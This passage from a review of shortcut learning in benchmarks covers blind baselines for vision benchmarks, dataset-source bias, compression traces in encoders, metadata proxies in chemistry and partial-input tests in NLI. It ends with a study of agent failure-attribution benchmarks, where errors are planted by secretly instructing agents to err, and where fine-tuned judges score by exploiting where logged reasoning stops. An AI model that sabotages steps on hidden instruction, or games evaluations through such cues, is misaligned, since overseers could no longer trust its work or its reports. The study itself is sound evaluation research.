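| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8% |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

MMMU consists of college-level questions in subjects such as medicine, engineering and art. GPT-4o answered about half of them without the images, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. It did slightly better than the small model in the previous table did with the images, although the two sets of questions differ a little. Training on other MMMU questions did not help Qwen2-7B. Brown and colleagues infer that success on MMMU without the images comes mostly from knowledge, while VSI-Bench and CV-Bench contain patterns that a model can learn from their questions.

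A second comparison, using the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision with language components of three sizes, supports this. On MMMU, blind scores rose with size, and a larger language component helped more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, blind scores stayed flat. Larger language models generally store more facts, but those facts don't include how often the answer to a VSI-Bench question is "2".

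The result for MMMU is less certain than the one for VSI-Bench. The gain is −0.7 when the score is the probability given to the correct option, but 5.4 points when it is the share of questions answered correctly. The part of MMMU used in the test also has only 847 multiple-choice questions, so the model trained on about 680 at a time, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. It might have found more regularities with more questions. A score obtained without the images also can't separate knowledge of a subject from memory of the test if a model's training data included MMMU questions.

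As on MMLU-Pro, training revealed clues that an untrained baseline had missed. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), which was screened to remove questions that models could answer without the images. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

A model can learn these regularities from other data, which answers the objection that a model under evaluation never sees the correct answers to other test questions. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without them, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the gain with the videos doesn't by itself show that the model's spatial understanding improved.

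A model can also need images in the test even when its improvement didn't depend on seeing them in training. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Training with the real diagrams raised its accuracy on new problems by 23.8 percentage points. Training with every diagram replaced by a grey rectangle still raised it by 12.5 points when the test included the real diagrams. Without diagrams in the test, none of their models gained more than 5 points. Testing only without diagrams would have correctly shown that the trained models needed them, but not that about half of the improvement was possible without diagrams in training.

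### Removing the predictable questions

Brown and colleagues also made a reduced version of VSI-Bench, VSI-Bench-Debiased. For each type of question, they wrote a filter to remove questions with predictable answers, such as one about the size of an object that is close to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The table shows how this changed the scores of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B.

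| Version | With videos | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Same number removed at random | – | – | 12.4 |

The blind score was expected to fall, since the filters targeted questions with predictable answers. The wider difference between scores with and without visual input is more informative, because removing questions at random left it unchanged. For Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, this difference grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points. It changed by less than a point for several models that had not scored well blind, since they had relied little on the regularities the filters removed.

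On the reduced version, fine-tuning on the 10,000 template questions still raised the blind score by 11.7 points, compared with 17.4 points when the model could see the videos. The filters also changed what the benchmark tests, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore present the reduced version as a separate benchmark, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

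An automatic procedure that repeatedly removed the questions with the highest bias scores worked less well, widening the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 at the same removal rate. Which questions are selected also depends heavily on the model used to compute the bias scores. When Brown and colleagues selected the 200 most suspicious questions, once with the language model and once with the random forest, the two lists shared few questions. A high bias score is therefore a reason to inspect a question, but not enough to justify deleting it automatically.

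### A benchmark that a blind model fails

Models still often score high without seeing the images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of questions from 18 benchmarks. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) gave a very different result. The benchmark has 522 tasks about things people infer at a glance from an image or video, such as whether a car would fit between two others. Models write their own answers, and another model checks whether each answer contains everything required. People scored 93.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

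GPT-6 Astra attempted every task three times without the images and videos. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Many of its successes were lucky guesses, since it would have passed the same 34 or so tasks each time if its 6.6% score had come from knowing the answers to a fixed set. Asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat, it correctly answered "behind" but changed its answer on the next two attempts. A few questions hinted at their answers. One asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model correctly suggested a flash flood.

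The task design helps to explain the low score, since written answers are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones and Guo and colleagues excluded tasks that require specialist knowledge. But in the blind test, the model was also instructed not to guess if it lacked information, so 6.6% may understate how many tasks it could pass if it always answered. The test also doesn't measure whether a model could exploit regularities across tasks, as this model wasn't trained on other tasks from the benchmark. There may be few such regularities, because people wrote each task for a different image or video without templates, but checking this would require a trained baseline.

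### When knowledge belongs in the test

Designers of a knowledge benchmark can argue that a high blind score is not a fault, because some legitimate questions need little from the image. Brown and colleagues allow for this argument, since they define a shortcut only for tasks meant to measure visual understanding and list "accept the bias" as one of a designer's options.

One MMMU question asks which pest is damaging a rose bud and includes a photograph of the bud covered in small insects. According to Zhang and colleagues, people can recognise the aphids in the photograph or work out the answer from the text, because aphids are a common pest of roses. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that a model knows about plant pests, but it does not show that the model can recognise an aphid.

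As with science questions answered from their options alone, this defence depends on the benchmark's purpose. It does not work for the first VQA data set, which was meant to contain questions that common sense alone could not answer. It also does not cover patterns specific to one benchmark, such as the fact that a bookcase is never the closer object in CV-Bench, because they are not part of any field of expertise.

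A filter based only on blind scores does not make this distinction. Yuan and colleagues removed every question that their five models answered correctly from the text alone more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions, which eliminated 40.7% of the 23,250 questions. After further filters for questions that were too easy or faulty, only 15.7% of MMMU remained. That loss may be reasonable for a benchmark of visual understanding, but the same filtering would discard many valid questions from a benchmark of expert knowledge, where reporting the blind score beside the full-input score would be better.

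## How a model can read metadata from the signal

A visual question answering model receives the question's wording as part of its input, but most full-input models never receive a file header or a hospital's name. Such metadata can raise a model's score only if the model can infer it from the signal, as it can infer the hospital from a chest X-ray or the person from an EEG. Researchers test for this by training a classifier to predict the metadata, instead of the usual label, from the same images or recordings. If the classifier beats chance on held-out items, the signal contains information about that metadata.

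### Name that dataset

In 2011, Torralba and Efros ran a test they called "Name That Dataset". They trained simple classifiers on 1,000 images from each of 12 object recognition data sets to identify which data set an image came from. On new images, the best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still improving as training images were added.

*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) describes the main causes of this bias. Collectors use different devices and prefer different viewpoints and lighting (capture bias), give different names to similar images (label bias), and choose different sets of categories (negative bias).

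Researchers have since built far larger and more varied image collections from the web. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned web images. After training on a million images from each, a neural network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A tiny network with about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

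Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three data sets from a pool of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and exceeded 80% in 16 cases. With all six data sets, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. As a control, they drew three random samples from YFCC alone and treated them as separate data sets. A network could memorise which training image belonged to which sample, but it scored about 33% on new images, no better than guessing. The high scores on the real data sets therefore came from differences between the collections.

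The datasets also differ in content. Liu and He corrupted the training and validation images to suppress faint traces such as compression artifacts. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blurring, 75.1% with strong noise and 68.4% when they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. Each corruption removes only some traces, but an image that small retains little evidence of how the original file was compressed, so the network was probably using the content too. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) identifies some of that content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people interacting, as one would expect from Flickr, while CC and DataComp have more advertisements and infographics.

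### When the label reveals the metadata

A classifier may recover a metadata field from the content a benchmark is meant to test, because that content can reveal the source. In the earlier two-hospital example, 400 of the 450 ill patients came from hospital A and 450 of the 550 healthy ones from hospital B. Suppose a classifier recognises the illness perfectly but finds no other sign of the hospital in the scans. If it guessed A for every ill patient and B for every healthy one, it would name the right hospital for 850 of the 1,000 scans. That is 85%, compared with 50% for always guessing the same hospital.

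Researchers can rule out the illness as the explanation for how a model identifies the hospital by running the test within one class. Among healthy patients, the illness can't help the model tell the hospitals apart, so an AUROC reliably above 0.5 must come from something else, such as the scanner or the patients' ages.

### Traces of compression and cameras

For some kinds of image processing, a cleaner solution is to assign the metadata at random. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) did this in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* to test 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (its features) for use in other tasks. They gave each training image a random JPEG setting, amount of sharpening, amount of resizing or resizing method. They then trained a linear classifier to recover that choice from the features, without changing the encoder. The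 choice was unrelated to the subject of the photograph, so the classifier could recover it only from traces of the processing.

The most sensitive encoders were vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn by matching images to captions. Some of them identified an image's JPEG setting, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% to 33% for guessing. Many of these changes are invisible to people.

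Photographers choose cameras and lenses to suit their subjects, so a model could identify the camera from the subject alone. Ramos and colleagues couldn't reassign the cameras that took existing photographs, so they used Flickr photographs with recorded camera details and covered the central 95% of each one, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. They also kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the train-test split. Every vision-language encoder they tested still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11.1% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. Accuracy was higher when they covered less of the image, which suggests that the subject also helps identify the camera.

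In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up study, five of the same researchers looked for the cause of this sensitivity. They tested the same four kinds of processing and six facts about the camera: its manufacturer, model, aperture, exposure time, light sensitivity (ISO) and focal length. The table shows how well a linear classifier recovered four of these traces from ResNet-50, a standard network. They had trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. The last column shows the results after two remedies: varying the colour and sharpness of the training images more, and adding a layer trained to hide the JPEG setting.

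| Trace | Possible values | Guessing | Ordinary training | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 6 | 16.7% | 37.3% | 24.7% |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | 63.4% | 46.9% |
| Manufacturer | 9 | 11.1% | 23.8% | 18.9% |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9% | 11.9% | 10.5% |

### How the traces affect object recognition

To test whether these traces interfere with recognising objects, both studies used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the labelled images with the most similar features. In the favourable condition, labelled images of the correct class have the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all the others have a different one. In the unfavourable condition, images of the correct class have the different setting, and all the others have the same setting as the test image. The photographs are the same in both conditions, so any difference in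 accuracy comes from the compression.

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the difference was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG settings and 4.2 for resizing. The remedies reduced these to 0.3 and 0.7, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.2% to 76.5%. The JPEG setting could still be recovered from the features well above chance, so features can contain a trace of the setting that has almost no effect on this classifier's answers.

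The two conditions are also deliberately extreme, because each test image needs its own set of labelled images. When Ramos and colleagues assigned the processing at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all the images had the same processing. Accuracy fell most when the traces were linked to the classes.

Ramos and colleagues found a similar effect with real cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. An encoder then had to match each photograph to its partner among photographs of other things. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the other photographs came from the partner's type of camera. When they came from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched, one of these encoders fell below 85% accuracy, because it sometimes ranked a different scene from a similar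 camera above the same scene from a different type of camera.

### Controlled correlations in ImageNet

*Invisible Shortcuts* attributes the sensitivity to links between metadata and image subject in the training data. The researchers measured the link between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Even if compression were unrelated to class, noise would produce values of about 0.03 and 0.04, roughly the square root of the ratio of classes to images. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to metadata, but the two versions also differ in size and content, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

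A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. At *p* = 0, compression was unrelated to class, and at *p* = 1, every image in a class had the same setting. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of several values of *p*.

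As *p* rose, the JPEG setting became easier to recover from the network's features and interfered more with object recognition. Resizing, manufacturer and aperture also became easier to recover, although the researchers had not linked them to the classes. The network had apparently become more sensitive to faint traces in general.

On the original test images, strong links lowered accuracy, while weak ones made no noticeable difference. But on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with *p*. A benchmark that kept the link in its test set would therefore have ranked the networks in the wrong order for object recognition.

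The accuracy of a metadata-only baseline would have given little warning. At *p* = 1, each JPEG setting belongs to about 45 classes. A classifier given only the setting would have to guess among them, so the formula for the best accuracy from metadata gives 22/1,000, or 2.2%. But a network that also receives the photograph can use the setting to rule out about 95% of the classes and choose among the rest.

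The experiment shows that such links can make a network sensitive to metadata, but most of the links it created were far stronger than the natural one. The closest evidence about the natural link is that the JPEG setting was harder to recover at *p* = 0 than after training on the original ImageNet. But random recompression also showed the network many settings within each class, which could explain the difference if it trained the network to ignore them.

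The researchers also used captions to group about 40 million web images with camera records into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers trained networks on three equal-sized subsets in which the link between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The strongest link consistently produced the most interference from the type of camera, and the weakest tended to produce the least. These links are closer to those in real data because the researchers created them by selecting images rather than altering them.

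### Predicting a material's properties from its likely author

Chemistry laboratories also specialise, so a material's composition may reveal who made it. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley trained a classifier to identify a study's author from the structure of a molecule tested in the study. Its top five guesses from 1,815 candidates included the right author 60% of the time. They then trained a second model to predict the molecule's biological activity from only the protein involved and the first model's author probabilities.

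Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, applied this two-stage design to five data sets compiled from published papers. Each material has a set of chemical descriptors, numbers calculated from its formula or structure. Jablonka trained three models on each data set:

1. The direct model predicts a property, such as a solar cell's efficiency, from the descriptors.
2. The metadata model predicts the paper's authors, journal and year from the same descriptors.
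3. The proxy model predicts the property using only the second model's predictions.

During testing, the proxy never receives the true author, journal or year. If it performs as well as the direct model, we can't tell from the direct model's score whether that model learned chemistry or learned to recognise where a material came from.

The descriptors revealed metadata. For perovskites, a family of solar-cell materials, the metadata model predicted which of the ten most prolific authors had reported each material, with an F1 score of 0.318. For porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), it estimated the publication year with an average error of about two years. But Jablonka generally divided the materials into folds at random, so several materials from one paper could be in both training and test folds, which makes authors easier to recognise than they would be from new papers.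 Blevins and Quigley used a stricter split that separates molecules by their core structure.

### The problem with a top-10% label

The most striking result was for perovskites, where the proxy identified materials in the top 10% for efficiency with an accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.899 for the direct model. On a similar task, identifying the 10% of MOFs most stable when heated, the proxy scored 0.901 and the direct model scored 0.923.

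Jablonka compared these scores with random guesses made in the same proportions as the classes. Guessing "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 90% of the time is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The majority baseline, always answering "no", is right 90% of the time.

| Method | Perovskites, top 10% | MOFs, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 0.899 | 0.923 |
| Proxy model | 0.900 | 0.901 |
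| Always "no" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Random guesses in proportion | 0.82 | 0.82 |

For perovskites, neither model is more accurate than always answering "no", so their equal accuracy is not evidence that the proxy matches a successful chemical model. Either model could still be useful, though. Suppose a model selects 100 of 1,000 materials and half of its choices are among the 100 best. It makes 50 false selections and misses 50 good materials, so its accuracy is 0.90, the same as always answering "no". But its balanced accuracy is 0.72, compared with 0.50 for always answering "no". Two models with accuracies near 0.90 could therefore differ greatly in how many good materials they find.

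Across 3,131 MOFs, the direct model gave about 72 more correct answers than always answering "no" would, while the proxy gave only about 3 more. The proxy's chance-corrected share is 4% against this majority baseline but 79% against random guessing, so its apparent success on this task comes almost entirely from the choice of baseline.

Jablonka acknowledges that the results depend on the metric. For heat stability, the effect shrinks or disappears under another metric, or when the models predict a temperature instead of a top-10% label. For perovskites, the size of the effect also varies between metrics. These two tasks therefore give only weak support to the claim that predicted metadata can nearly match a direct model.

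The evidence for a partial effect is better on two other tasks. The first was predicting whether a MOF survives the removal of the solvent used to make it. The proxy's accuracy was 0.655, below the direct model's, but it beat the random-guess baseline on every metric and came close to the direct model on some, including precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. The second was predicting the wavelength of light emitted by molecules used in displays. The proxy's average error was higher than the direct model's but lower than that of always predicting the mean. This task has no classes, so an uneven split between classes can't explain the result.

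For battery capacity, the proxy did no better than always predicting the mean, even though this was the largest data set, with 33,701 entries. Jablonka takes this as evidence that such shortcuts depend on the data set and are not an inevitable product of machine learning. It also shows that the two-stage procedure doesn't automatically give a positive result. But the proxy has to predict the metadata from the descriptors and then the property from the metadata, and either step could have failed. The metadata model was mediocre at identifying battery authors. Giving the second stage the true authors, journals and years would help to show which step failed. When Jablonka did this for the light-emitting molecules, the true metadata worked about as well as the predicted metadata.

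### Chemical information in predicted metadata

Even a proxy that clearly matched the direct model would be open to another objection. Its inputs are all calculated from the chemical descriptors, so a predicted author or year may simply summarize the chemistry. Suppose one laboratory works only with zirconium and its materials are unusually stable. The metadata model could learn to predict that laboratory whenever a material contains zirconium, and the proxy could learn that the laboratory's materials are stable. Together, the two models would apply the rule that materials with zirconium are stable, which may be chemically valid.

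A predicted year can work the same way. A case study by FAIRmat, a German research-data consortium, found that models trained on older perovskite data do worse on modern compositions. If compositions have changed as solar cells improved, a model that predicts a recent year may be recognising a better type of material. The JPEG experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assigned the settings at random, but researchers cannot randomly assign authors to materials that already exist.

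Jablonka's central claim is only that a good score doesn't show whether a model has learned chemistry or is relying on metadata. Jablonka recommends testing models on research groups or years left out of training. A rule that depends on recognising a laboratory should fail on materials from a new one. But new laboratories and later years also bring unfamiliar chemistry, so a model that had learned only chemistry could do worse too.

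Researchers could measure how much chemistry passes through the proxy by replacing the authors with artificial groups. They would sort the materials into as many groups as there are authors, using chemical similarity alone, and run the two stages again. If the predicted groups worked as well as the predicted authors, the proxy's score would be no evidence that authorship matters. If the predicted authors worked clearly better, they would be adding information that a general chemical grouping does not capture.

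## Whether a model uses the shortcut, and what a low baseline score leaves open

A high baseline score shows that a shortcut exists, but a model given the full input may not be using it. A baseline can detect only links between the label and the information it receives, so even if it scores low, there may still be a shortcut in information it lacked or in a combination of clues.

### A code split between two sentences

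Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show how a shortcut can escape every partial-input baseline. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis of each item in SNLI, the benchmark about whether one sentence implies another. Together, the two words give away the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
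|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Suppose the items contain only the code words, and the nine combinations are equally common. Each row and each column contains every label once, so knowing just one of the two words leaves all three labels equally likely. A baseline that sees one sentence therefore can't beat 33.3%, while a model that sees both can memorise the nine combinations and score 100%. Each code word alone carries 0 bits of usable information about the label, and the pair carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

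Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%, closing 15% of the gap to a perfect score. In one example, the noun "camera" helped the classifier correctly label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. In the most similar training items, children were smiling at a camera.

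Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person would see no contradiction between "camera" and a crying boy. Other cases are less clear. For example, the noun "train" helped with the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys", but the train could be a toy, so some of the 15% may come from ordinary evidence in the premise.

Metadata can combine with the signal in the same way. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, the JPEG setting alone was almost useless for identifying the class, but it could help a network that also saw the photograph. Researchers can test more combinations of fields and input parts, but they can't list every shortcut in advance.

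### Editing the premise by hand

The high scores of hypothesis-only baselines on SNLI led many researchers to suspect that full-input models ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using an evidence intervention, which changes the evidence and holds the rest of the item fixed.

Researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on both sentences of each SNLI item, and it scored 91%. A copy trained on the hypotheses alone scored 70%. They then chose test items that the hypothesis-only copy or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain clues, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox through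 a green field, so the hypothesis contradicts it. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label, which is now wrong. On average, the full-input RoBERTa gave the new label for 73% of the 300 edited items. The word-counting model did so for only 16%, so the edits had not simply introduced obvious new clue words. On a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely, RoBERTa was right on about 75% of another 300 edited items.

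Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that they are. Their results support this for five of the six possible label changes, on which RoBERTa scored between 76% and 90%. It scored only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, and with 50 items per change, that is hard to distinguish from the 33% expected from guessing. Its average across all six changes is also well below its 91% on the original test, either because the old clues still influenced it or because the edited items were harder.

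### Swapping in a random premise

Editing premises by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing each premise with one from another randomly chosen item. They took the items a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and calculated the percentage whose label changed after the swap, since two unrelated sentences should be neutral. They call this percentage attentiveness and measured it on ten data sets.

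The results differed more between data sets than between models. The fine-tuned models changed 97% to 100% of their answers on RTE, a small inference benchmark, and 47% to 82% on MultiNLI. The best hypothesis-only model had scored 61.7% on MultiNLI against a majority baseline of 35.4%, so a strong hypothesis-only baseline coincided with models whose answers often did not depend on the premise.

But on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark, the question-only baseline scored as high as 98.5%, yet attentiveness was about 98%, so the models that saw the real passages clearly used them. The baseline score probably overstates the shortcut in the benchmark, because the baseline received an unrelated passage with the correct answer inserted, and the answer may have looked out of place.

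Accuracy and attentiveness can move in opposite directions. GPT-3's accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% without worked examples to 77.4% with nine, while its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised some of the benchmark, but they couldn't check its training data.

The test relies on random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs from each data set by hand and dropped SNLI because "neutral" was right for only 70% of its pairs. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and many mention a man or a woman, so two random sentences often seem to describe the same person doing incompatible things. High attentiveness also doesn't prove that a model reasons well. A model that answered "entailment" whenever two sentences shared many words would pass, because random pairs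 share few words.

A model can also ignore the premise because of something it learned outside the benchmark. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B four worked examples but no training on the task. They replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas". After the change, the premise no longer implies the hypothesis that Bush is a politician from Texas.

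If the models had separately labeled a hypothesis as true, they were about twice as likely to answer wrongly that it followed from a random premise. About a tenth of the random premises happened to imply the hypothesis, which is too few to explain the whole effect. A baseline trained on the benchmark's hypotheses could miss this shortcut, because it depends on facts a language model learned from its general training text, not on a pattern in the benchmark.

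Another option is to make the premise uninformative. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) did this with SNLI and compared hypotheses that contain known clues with hypotheses that don't. RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher on those with clues, so the model had learned to use them. But this test only shows what the model does when the premise can't help it. With a real premise, it might rely on the clues much less, as the hand-edited items suggest.

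### Evidence shuffling

Shao turns the random swap into a single number for a model and a benchmark:

ΔEvi = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with swapped evidence

The questions and official labels stay the same, and only the evidence moves between items. Shao repeats the swap eight times and averages the results. If a model ignores the evidence, its answers don't change and ΔEvi is zero. But a ΔEvi of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the evidence, since a poor model's answers may change without becoming less accurate.

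ΔEvi also cannot reach 1 on many tasks. Suppose a benchmark has three equally common labels and a model answers perfectly. If random evidence makes every item neutral, the model will answer "neutral" every time, which still matches a third of the official labels. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 33%, so ΔEvi is 0.67.

The table gives results for a logistic regression on word counts and for BERT and similar small language models. The task in FEVER is to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and the task in HotpotQA is to answer questions that require several passages. Shao derived the HotpotQA labels by applying a rule to the original data.

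| Benchmark | Logistic regression | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.010 | 0.256 to 0.367 |
| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | near zero | 0.002 or less |

The logistic regression's result on SNLI is the false negative described earlier. BERT's 0.367 is more than half of the 0.67 a perfect model would get. Shao therefore recommends repeating the test with stronger models whenever the result is near zero. A model that uses the evidence may also use a shortcut. SciBERT, a model related to BERT, had a ΔEvi of 0.264 on SNLI and scored 59.8% when trained on the hypotheses alone.

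ΔEvi on HotpotQA stayed at zero with stronger models, but this is hard to interpret because nearly all the test questions have the same label. A model that always gives that label scores 96.3% whatever evidence it is given, so its ΔEvi is zero even if the few remaining labels depend on the evidence.

Shao mainly argues that a metadata score can look only moderately high on a benchmark where the evidence makes no difference. In Shao's artificial version of HotpotQA, metadata alone reached 64.3% of the full model's accuracy, and ΔEvi was zero. Shao built that data set to behave this way and found no natural benchmark that does, so the example shows that this can happen but not that it is common.

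### Finding the step where an AI agent failed

The most detailed study of whether models use a known shortcut concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in a series of steps. When an agent fails at a task, its developers want to know which step caused the failure. Failure-attribution benchmarks test whether another model, called a judge, can find that step in the agent's log.

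*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three such benchmarks. Failures in Who&When Pro are created by secretly instructing an agent to make a mistake at one step and then letting it continue, so the faulty step is known. Finding that step is supposed to require comparing steps. In one run, for example, an agent playing a text game decides to put a book in its place, although an earlier step shows it hasn't found the book.

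Xu and Gao propose four tests:

1. Input restriction is a partial-input or metadata-only baseline. Their main version gives each step a score s based on its own text xₜ, its position t and the number of steps T, and then picks the step with the highest score:

   predicted step = argmaxₜ s(xₜ, t, T)

   The score never depends on the text of other steps, so this baseline can't check one step against another.

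2. Cue following measures whether a judge's answer moves when a clue moves. If f(X) is the judge's answer for run X, c(X) is the step the clue points to, and τ(X) is the run after the researchers have moved the clue, then

   follow rate = P( f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X)) | f(X) = c(X) and c(τ(X)) ≠ c(X) )

The condition limits the test to runs where the judge originally chose the step the clue pointed to and where the clue actually moved. The faulty step stays in place.

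3. Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the runs that the baseline gets wrong. It can mislead on its own, so Xu and Gao also report the gains G, the share of all runs that only the judge gets right, and the losses L, the share that only the baseline gets right:

   judge's accuracy − baseline's accuracy = G − L

In 168 runs by an agent that answers questions about videos, always guessing that the error was in the final step missed the error in 45 runs. GPT-4.1 found the error in 27 of those 45 runs, a residual accuracy of 60%. But it missed the error in 39 runs where the guess was right, so overall it was 7.1 points less accurate than the guess.

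4. Aggregation checks whether a ranking survives a change in the metric or in the mix of failures.

### Where the reasoning stops

Who&When Pro includes 311 runs by ALFAgent, the text-game agent, each 30 steps long. The log records the agent's reasoning at each step up to and including the inserted error, but only its actions in the resumed run that follows. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs, or 99.7%. This rule is a metadata-only baseline because it checks only whether the reasoning field is empty. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found the error 58.8% of the time.

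The wording of the faulty step is also a clue. A logistic regression on the words of each step, trained on other tasks, found the error in all 311 runs. It gave high weights to common words such as "already", "keeps" and "now". Without the reasoning, its accuracy fell to 21.2%. On 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents, whose reasoning almost always continues to the end, the same method found 95.2% of the errors.

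A one-step classifier can succeed for a legitimate reason, because some mistakes are stated openly enough for a careful reader to spot them from the step alone. In one run, the agent argues that a CD will do instead of a cellphone because both are small handheld media devices. But the classifier also found the faulty step in the run with the missing book, where the step sounds reasonable unless the reader knows what came before. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't separate plainly stated mistakes from traces of the inserted instruction. Either way, a classifier can score high on these runs without comparing steps.

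To test whether judges rely on the point where the reasoning stops, Xu and Gao filled the empty fields after the error. In one version, they added the same generic sentence to each field. In the other, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not told where the error was, wrote a sentence for each step giving a plausible purpose for the agent's action. Both versions extend the reasoning to step 30 and leave the faulty step unchanged.

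They tested judges with no training on the benchmark. They also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on ALFAgent's labels, training each model twice and testing it on tasks that were not in its training data.

| Judge | Original | No reasoning | Generic sentence added | Task reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 15.1% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 15.1% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
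| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4% | 9.6% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 8.7%, 15.8% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100%, 99.7% | 8.4%, 8.4% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

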